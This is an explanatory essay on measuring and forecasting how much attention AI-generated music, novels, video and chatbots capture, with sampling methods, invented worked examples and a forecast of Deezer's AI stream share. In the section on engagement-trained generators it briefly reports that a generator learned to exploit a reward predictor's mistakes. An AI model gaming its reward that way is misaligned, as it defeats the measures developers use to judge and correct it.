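AI work can capture a large share of attention even if most of it fails, because a few hits can account for most of the volume. On Spotify, about 7% of AI tracks had enough plays to earn royalties between January and May 2026. Of those, 76.5%, or about 460,000 tracks, earned less than $10 each, for a total of at most $4.6 million. The remaining royalty-earning tracks, 1.7% of all AI tracks, therefore earned at least $8.8 million, or about two-thirds of AI tracks' royalties.

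A random sample of AI tracks will usually miss the hits. Suppose a service has 10,000 AI tracks, of which 9,990 get 100 plays each and ten get a million each, for a total of about 11 million plays. A random sample of 100 tracks has a 90% chance of including no hits, in which case a researcher would estimate a total of one million plays, about a tenth of the true figure. The median number of plays per track is useful for predicting how a new upload will do, but it is almost irrelevant to the share of attention that AI work gets.

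### Sampling minutes instead of items

A better way to measure attention share is to sample time. A music or video service could remove bot activity from its logs, draw 1,000 random minutes of real use, and check who or what made the item playing in each one. Items would appear in proportion to the time people spent on them, so tracks that nobody plays wouldn't appear at all. A sample of 1,000 is also small enough for the service to ask uploaders for project files or other evidence when a detector's result is unclear, and to report AI-assisted work separately.

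The service should also record how each play began. Here are invented results for a music service that recommends AI tracks.

| How the play began | Minutes sampled | AI-generated | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommender chose the track | 600 | 30 | 5.0% |
| Listener chose the track | 400 | 8 | 2.0% |
| All plays | 1,000 | 38 | 3.8% |

The 95% confidence interval for the total is about 2.6% to 5.0%. If the service stopped recommending AI tracks and listeners' own choices stayed the same, the AI share of all listening would fall from 3.8% to about 0.8%.

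Outside researchers could do something similar with volunteers who share their listening or viewing histories. Sampling 20 minutes from each of 500 people would be better than sampling 1,000 minutes from each of ten, because one person's minutes tend to be alike. Volunteers may differ from other users, and their histories may not show whether the recommender chose an item. Even so, a rough estimate would come closer to testing the market claim than counts of uploads or of clips shown to a single new account.

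## Using the measurements to forecast future systems

A test of past or present models predicts how future ones will perform only if the measure still captures the same behaviour, the audience is still similar, and the forecaster knows how fast models have been improving on that measure. If a 2026 test finds that AI clips get 5% less watch time than human-made ones, that result doesn't show whether the gap was 20% or zero in 2024, so forecasters can't use it alone to predict the gap in 2028.

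### Results from different years

One tempting way to find the rate of improvement is to put published results in date order.

| Year of test | AI work | Measure | AI compared with human work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Banner images from Stable Diffusion 2 | Clicks | 7% lower |
| 2024 | Ads from seven image generators | Clicks | No difference on average |
| 2026 | ChatGPT short stories | Readers' engagement ratings | 8% higher |
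| 2026 | Video ads from Sora 2 | Predicted short-term sales | 14% lower |

A straight line fitted to the first three rows rises by about five percentage points a year and predicts that AI work will be 18% ahead of human work in 2028. If the fourth row is included, the line is nearly flat and predicts that AI work will still be about 1% behind in 2028.

Neither line shows a meaningful trend, because the studies used different comparisons and audiences. The 2024 ads competed with a $9 stock photo, and the Sora ads competed with commercials that big brands had paid for and approved. Paid readers rated the stories, while most people who saw the banners scrolled past them. Statistical corrections can't make up for having so few results, as Hölbling and colleagues' implausible ranking of GPT-3 above GPT-4 suggests.

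### A test that could show a trend

A better test would compare several generations of models with the same human works, on the same measure, in the same month. Researchers could pick 60 human-made clips and write a brief for each. Models from 2023, 2024, 2025 and 2026 would each make one clip per brief. The researchers would then show all 300 clips to randomly chosen viewers and record the seconds watched per showing. Because the human clips and the viewers would be the same throughout, differences between the models' scores would come from the models.

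Here are invented results, with two curves that a forecaster might fit to them.

| Model's year | Measured gap with human clips | Straight line | Gap that halves each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | −12% | −10.8% | −12% |
| 2024 | −6% | −7.4% | −6% |
| 2025 | −3% | −3.9% | −3% |
| 2026 | −1.5% | −0.5% | −1.5% |
| 2029 | unknown | +9.9% | −0.2% |

If each measured gap has a margin of error of three points, both curves fit the data, but only one shows AI clips eventually overtaking human ones. Models that learn by imitating human work might level off near its quality, which favours the halving curve, but this reason for levelling off doesn't apply to models that learn from viewers' reactions.

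The researchers could check a curve by fitting it to the models up to 2025 and recording its forecast for the 2026 model before testing that model.

Exner and colleagues came closest to this design when they remade 48 of the 2023 ads with newer models, but they didn't run the new versions, so nobody knows whether those ads would have drawn more clicks.

### Better single items

Future models could capture more attention simply by making better songs, clips and stories. How much this matters for the market claim depends on how much of the media people see is AI-generated. If people spent twice as long on each AI item as on each human one, AI items would take up 5.8% of their total time when they made up 3% of the items people saw, and 57% when they made up 40%.

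Some songs made largely with AI are already hits. The Korea Daily's *AI music — '0 Copyright Fee' AI Track Claims #1 on Melon Chart* (2026) reports that a rock ballad by an AI act called MEOMURU spent three days in November at the top of the Melon Top 100, a major South Korean chart. AI made the melody, arrangement and vocals, but two experienced ballad producers designed the lyrics and overall direction, so the song is closer to AI-assisted than AI-generated. People first used it as background music for short videos, and it then climbed past new releases by idol groups with large fan bases.

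Novels are stronger evidence because they show AI work taking a large share of a whole market. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026), by Tuhin Chakrabarty and colleagues, covers 14,419 self-published genre novels from January 2023 to March 2026, with Amazon sales records for each. The researchers ran every book through an AI detector and called the AI text "substantial" if it made up more than a quarter of the book. According to IT之家's *AI挤压作家收入* (2026), a Chinese technology site's report on the study, about 20% of the novels passed that threshold, AI novels had about 20% of sales in 2026, and about a third of new bestseller-list entries contained some AI text.

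The pattern in music is very different. AI tracks make up nearly half of Deezer's uploads but at most 3% of its plays. Chakrabarty and colleagues point out that genre readers keep wanting familiar plots and new titles, which AI can supply cheaply. Amazon's readers also had no way to avoid AI novels. None of the books with substantial AI text disclosed it, according to *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), which summarises the study.

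The comparison with music has weaknesses. The sales records cover the roughly 500,000 ebooks that make up about 95% of daily sales, so the sample may leave out many AI novels that nobody bought. A novel with 30% AI text may also owe its success to the person who wrote the other 70%. IT之家 reports that the number of novels, apparently the AI ones, rose 38-fold in three years while their quarterly revenue rose ninefold, so revenue per title fell by about three-quarters.

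### Generators that learn from engagement

A company can also train a generator directly on people's responses. The generator makes several versions of a post, and the company publishes them, records the clicks, and trains the generator to produce more posts like the ones that got the most clicks. Unlike picking the best of many drafts, this also improves the average draft.

The main difficulty is noise. A company needs to show each of two posts about 5,300 times to have an 80% chance of telling one that 4% of viewers like from one that 3% like. *RLNVR* (2025), which describes a method for training a model on real responses to social media posts, lists other problems. Nobody can verify that a popular post was good, and users can manipulate the numbers.

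Developers fill gaps in the measurements with predictions. *Recommendation as Generation* (2026) describes a video-generation system that uses clicks and purchases as its core reward and adds estimates from the models that already rank items for users. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) uses an AI model to simulate users. The model is prompted to predict whether a particular person would like, share, save or dislike a video and what they would comment. The prompt includes warnings that people often enjoy a video without pressing "like", and that kind comments may come from sympathy more than from interest in the video. *AgenticGen* (2026) applies reward-guided generation to video advertising.

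A generator trained on predicted rewards can learn to exploit the predictor's mistakes, as happened in Lee and colleagues' trial with ad texts. Training on real clicks is safer, but even the landscape ads that Daviet and Nishimura tuned on clicks had a much smaller lead when they ran again 18 months later.

People already do a slower version of this by hand. Jiaru Tang, Xiaoting Yu and colleagues studied makers of viral AI videos in China between 2023 and 2025. According to *Behind "AI slop"* (2026), a summary from the Australian research centre ADM+S, a typical maker could produce more than 50 clips a week. They copied formats that had already gone viral, tested variations and dropped the failures. Some earned the equivalent of A$2,700 to A$7,000 a month. An automated system could run the same loop with thousands of clips, though it would still need viewers to test them on.

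Human-made work can benefit from similar tuning. *Billion-Scale Thumbnail Optimization for Uncurated Short-Form Videos via Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) describes a system that chooses preview pictures for billions of videos on a large platform, most of which come without one that the creator picked. A multi-armed bandit is a method that shows several options and gradually favours the ones that do best. For each picture, the system starts with a guess from software that judges image quality, then updates it as people click or scroll past. If the guess is worth *a* clicks in *m* showings, and the picture then gets *k* clicks in *n* showings, the new estimate is

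(*a* + *k*) / (*m* + *n*).

Suppose two frames from a home video both start at 5 clicks in 100 showings. Over the next 200 showings of each, one gets 16 clicks and the other gets 4. Their estimated click rates become 7% and 3%, and the system will mostly show the better frame. A parent who films a toddler gets this help for free, so engagement data will not widen the gap between AI and human work as much as a test of AI work alone would suggest.

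### Items for one person

An AI system can make a different item for every viewer. In *Recommendation as Generation*, a recommendation model turns each user's interests into codes, the codes become written instructions, and a video model makes a video from the instructions. Training rewards the system when the instructions and the finished video both match the codes.

The evidence that personalisation holds attention is mixed. Readers felt more empathy for AI-written stories based on the readers' own experiences than for human-written stories, when they weren't told who had written them. Personalising political arguments increased their effect on opinions by less than one point out of 100.

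Recommenders already personalise human-made media by picking from enormous catalogues, so generating an item for a particular person helps most when the catalogue has nothing that suits them. Suppose a recommender can try 100 stories on a reader. If each has a 5% chance of suiting them perfectly, there is a 99% chance that at least one will, which leaves little for AI to add. If the reader has unusual tastes and the chance is 0.5% per story, the recommender finds a perfect match only 39% of the time, so a generator that succeeds 60% of the time would do better.

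Personalised media should therefore do best with unusual requests, such as a bedtime story about a child's own dog. It should do worse where people want to share an experience, since nobody else has heard a song made for one listener. Cost will also slow the growth of personalised video. Sora cost roughly $2 per daily user per day when it was running, which would be hard to cover with advertising.

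### Systems that reply

Unlike a song or film, a chatbot can hold attention by answering. A companion chatbot also plays a lasting character, such as a friend or partner, who remembers earlier conversations. No human entertainer can talk privately with a million people every evening, so the closest human comparison is a friend, which most tests of AI media don't include.

The best evidence about keeping people in conversation comes from the persuasion contest in which participants stayed longer with a slowed-down AI than with trained debaters. But researchers had paid the participants to start the conversations, which were about politics.

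General use of AI is growing quickly. In Deezer and Ipsos's 2026 survey of eight countries, 25% of people said they used AI every day, up seven points in a year, and 49% used it at least weekly, up 13 points. These figures combine office work and homework with companionship. Asking a chatbot to fix a spreadsheet probably takes time from work, while chatting with a companion late at night may take it from television.

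Even heavy use by a minority can be a small share of total media time. Suppose people spend an average of 400 minutes a day on all media, and a quarter of them spend 20 of those minutes with a chatbot. Chatbots then account for an average of 5 minutes per person, or 1.25% of the total. For chatbots to reach 10%, that quarter would have to spend 160 minutes a day with them, or everyone would have to spend 40.

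To learn whether companion chatbots will take time from other media, researchers could give a random half of several thousand volunteers free access for six months, without paying anyone to use it. They would compare the two groups' total minutes on video, music, games and messages. Minutes in the sixth month would matter more than those in the first, when curiosity is highest. Forecasters should also state whether "AI's share of attention" includes conversations with chatbots. If it does, AI could take a tenth of people's media time while AI music stays below 3% of plays.

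### What limits the share

Total hours are fixed or nearly fixed, so AI work can grow only by displacing something else. If hours on a music service stay constant, AI music would have to take about half the time people now spend on human music, including their favourite old records, to go from 2% to 50% of listening.

Distrust is also a limit, but it is not rising everywhere. In the United States, the share of people who see AI as a valuable tool for musicians fell 17 points in a year to 37%, according to Deezer. Across the eight countries, 60% wanted charts to exclude fully AI-generated tracks. Yet the share of streaming users who wanted to filter out such tracks fell from 45% in the 2025 survey to 41%, and fewer people than before said they had never heard one.

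Labels reduce AI's share of clicks by a smaller percentage than they reduce clicks on AI ads. Suppose AI ads are 40% of the ads people see and get as many clicks per ad as human ones. If every AI ad carried a label that reduced its clicks by 31.5%, as disclosure did for the beauty ads on Google, AI's share of all clicks would fall from 40% to 31%. Labels also reduce AI's share only if people use them. Coral Hart, who told the *Guardian* she has written 370 novels with AI since 2025 under 21 pen names, advises other authors not to disclose their use of AI, according to Entangled Text's *Rowohlt drops Orélien's novel* (2026).

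Human creators can use the same AI tools, which raises the standard AI-generated work has to beat. A 2029 test that used only human clips from 2023 would therefore overstate AI's lead, so it should also include new human work. The more creators use these tools, the more attention goes to AI-assisted work rather than to AI-generated or unassisted work.

Platforms and rights organisations can change how much attention AI-generated media gets fastest. Deezer plans to let users remove AI tracks from their search results by the end of 2026. South Korea's main music copyright association doesn't register songs made with AI, so the producers of the Melon hit currently receive no songwriting royalties for it. That policy discourages producers but could encourage services to play AI songs, since a song without songwriters to pay may be cheaper.

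### Past forecasts

In a 2016 survey, AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI would write a *New York Times* bestseller by 2059. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports that 296 researchers surveyed in 2019 gave the same chance by 2034.

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The researchers' combined forecast gave at least a 50% chance that by 2028 AI could make a song that experienced listeners couldn't distinguish from a new one by a particular artist, such as Taylor Swift. For 33 of the survey's 39 tasks, including making a song good enough for the US Top 40 and writing a *New York Times* bestseller, the forecast reached a 50% chance by 2033.

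Neither the song nor the book question has a clear answer yet.

| Forecast | What has happened | Problem with the wording |
|---|---|---|
| AI can make a song good enough for the US Top 40 | "Rubberz", apparently AI-generated, reached no. 58; a partly AI-made ballad topped a Korean chart | A song can be good enough and still not chart |
| AI can write a book good enough for the *New York Times* bestseller list | Novels with AI text are on Amazon's bestseller lists | Doesn't define how much a person may contribute |
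| AI will reach "superhuman persuasion" | AI beat elite debaters in text chats, but had little effect in eight weeks of ordinary use | No measure, setting or date |

Grace and colleagues called a task feasible if one of the best-funded labs could do it within a year, whether or not it chose to. That is a sensible definition of capability, but music charts can't show whether AI has met it, because a brilliant AI song may fail if nobody promotes it and a weak one may succeed if a famous person releases it.

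"Rubberz" shows both this problem and the difficulty of proving who made a song. It was a hit for Fenix Flexin, an established Los Angeles rapper, and both he and his producer denied that it was AI-generated. Stereogum's *Fenix Flexin's "Rubberz" Seemingly Confirmed As AI-Generated By Treblo Exec* (2026) reports that the music generator Treblo's own detection tool rated the song "very likely Treblo", and that the company's co-founder said someone appeared to have used its model. Stereogum called the song "genuinely terrible", so its success may be better evidence of an audience for catchy jokes than of the quality of AI music.

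Books can be harder still to classify. Thélyson Orélien's novel *C'était ça ou mourir* sold nearly 35,000 copies in France in five weeks and won several prizes before an anonymous account posted detector results suggesting that AI had written it. According to *Did AI write the French book of the year?* (Thomas, 2026), Orélien and his French publisher deny this. A blogger ran 20 of his texts from 2010 to 2017 through the same detector, which classed 14 as human, six as mixed and none as AI. This makes it less likely that the detector misreads his style, but it doesn't prove that AI wrote the novel. The German publisher Rowohlt has cancelled its edition, citing undisclosed use of AI, according to Entangled Text. A forecast that an AI-written book will become a bestseller would need a rule for cases like this, such as counting only books whose author or publisher admits that AI wrote most of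 the text.

Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote in October 2023 that he expected superhuman persuasion well before superhuman general intelligence. He did not say how to test this, so his supporters can cite the text-chat results and his critics can cite the eight weeks of ordinary use.

Deezer cites a study for CISAC, an international body of authors' societies, which estimated that nearly 25% of music creators' revenues, as much as €4 billion, would be "at risk" by 2028. Nobody will be able to check that forecast, because revenue "at risk" can't be measured. A forecast of AI tracks' share of royalties, which was about 0.3% on Spotify in early 2026, would be easy to check.

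The way a question is asked can also change a forecast by more than a decade. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers for the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of beating humans at every task, and asked others for the probability that this would happen by a particular year. The combined answers put this 17 years away with the first format and 34 with the second. Zhang and colleagues recommend collecting a whole probability curve from each forecaster, because a forecast given as a single date counts as a complete failure even if it is one week late.

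Past forecasts of AI progress in general don't support a simple correction either. Experts and skilled amateur forecasters underestimated progress on three AI benchmarks, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. For 2025, AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that forecasters were about right on benchmarks, too low on AI companies' revenue and too high on how much the public would care about AI. Assuming everything happens sooner would have improved the revenue forecast but worsened the forecast of public concern.

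### Most attention or a small share?

The case that AI will eventually hold most attention rests mainly on the novels. AI novels went from almost nothing to about a fifth of sales in their market in roughly three years, and newer models have since overtaken the ones used to write them. Readers rarely noticed or didn't mind, and no recommender held the books back. Production costs are near zero, generators are beginning to learn directly from clicks, and chatbots hold attention in a way that human media can't at scale. On this view, music is an exception because Deezer suppresses AI tracks and old hits give human musicians a huge head start. Both advantages could weaken, because platforms can change their rules and each year's new listeners have fewer memories of the old hits.

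The case for forecasting a small AI share is that a few works take most of the attention, and AI music falls furthest behind human music among the biggest hits, even on Spotify. People follow singers and authors as much as songs and books, and AI acts gain fewer plays from a hit than human acts do. On this view, AI novels did well because genre readers care more about plot than author, and Sora's short life is a better guide to most other media than the novels' success.

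A few observations would separate the two.

| Observation | If AI is heading for most attention | If its share will stay small |
|---|---|---|
| Plays per AI track when the recommender treats all new tracks alike | Close to plays per human track | Still far below |
| AI's share of the 100 most popular new works | Rises along with its share of releases | Stays close to zero |
| AI novels' sales after Amazon labels them | Barely change | Fall sharply |
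| Use of an all-AI feed after a year | Steady | Collapses, as Sora's did |

The first observation matters most because it removes the platform's influence, and any large music service could make it within weeks. Current evidence suggests that the answer differs by medium. AI may well take a large share of genre fiction and cheap children's video, where audiences want more of the same and seldom care who made it, but it seems much less likely to draw listeners away from songs by well-known artists.

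### A worked forecast

A forecast that others can check needs a source, a date and rules for unclear cases. For music, one could forecast the share of all streams that Deezer will attribute to fully AI-generated tracks in its last announcement of 2027. If Deezer publishes a range, the midpoint counts. If it publishes no figure in 2027, the forecast is void. Bot streams count if Deezer includes them in its figure, as it appears to do now.

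The base rate comes from Deezer's earlier figures. AI's share of streams rose from about 0.5% in November 2025 to between 1% and 3% in April 2026, and Deezer has repeated that range since. "No change" is a better starting point for a forecast than the earlier growth rate. Extending the rise from 0.5% to 2%, the midpoint of the range, would mean assuming that the share quadruples every five months, which the flat figures since April contradict.

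Fake and genuine plays will probably change differently over time, so it helps to separate them. If 70% of AI streams are fraudulent, AI's 2% share of streams consists of 1.4 percentage points of fake plays and 0.6 points of genuine ones.

1. Genuine plays should grow. By the end of 2027 Deezer will have received about 60% more AI tracks than by the end of 2026 at the current pace, and newer models will probably make better ones. Multiplying 0.6 by 1.5 gives 0.9 points.
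2. The new filter will remove some of them. Many people who say they want it won't bother to switch it on. If one listener in ten does, and they had listened to as much AI music as anyone else, genuine plays fall by a tenth, to about 0.8 points.
3. Fake plays should fall. Deezer plans to delete tracks linked to fraud, according to Belfiore (2026), in *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour*. Fraudsters will upload replacements, so a cut of a quarter seems reasonable, which leaves about 1.05 points.

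The total is about 1.9%, almost the same as today, although genuine listening has grown by a third.

For the range, the forecaster can push the assumptions in each direction.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI share of streams now | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| Genuine plays by the end of 2027 | Unchanged, 0.3 points | Up by a third, 0.8 points | Tripled, 2.7 points |
| Fake plays by the end of 2027 | Halved, 0.35 points | Down by a quarter, 1.05 points | Unchanged, 2.1 points |
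| Forecast | about 0.7% | about 1.9% | 4.8% |

A reasonable forecast is 1.9%, with an 80% chance that the published figure falls between 0.7% and 5%. The remaining 20% covers events outside these assumptions. Deezer might ban AI tracks altogether, which would lower the share, or put them back into recommendations, which would raise it. The share would also rise if several songs like the Melon hit became popular in France. A share above 10% by the end of 2027 seems very unlikely, perhaps one chance in fifty, because genuine listening would have to grow more than tenfold or much more fraud would have to get past Deezer's filters.

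The forecaster should update the estimates as new information arrives. If Deezer reports a share of 4% in spring 2027, the forecaster should check whether the extra plays came from listeners or bots before raising the central estimate. If Deezer starts to count AI-assisted tracks, its figure will no longer measure the same thing, and the forecaster should write a new question.
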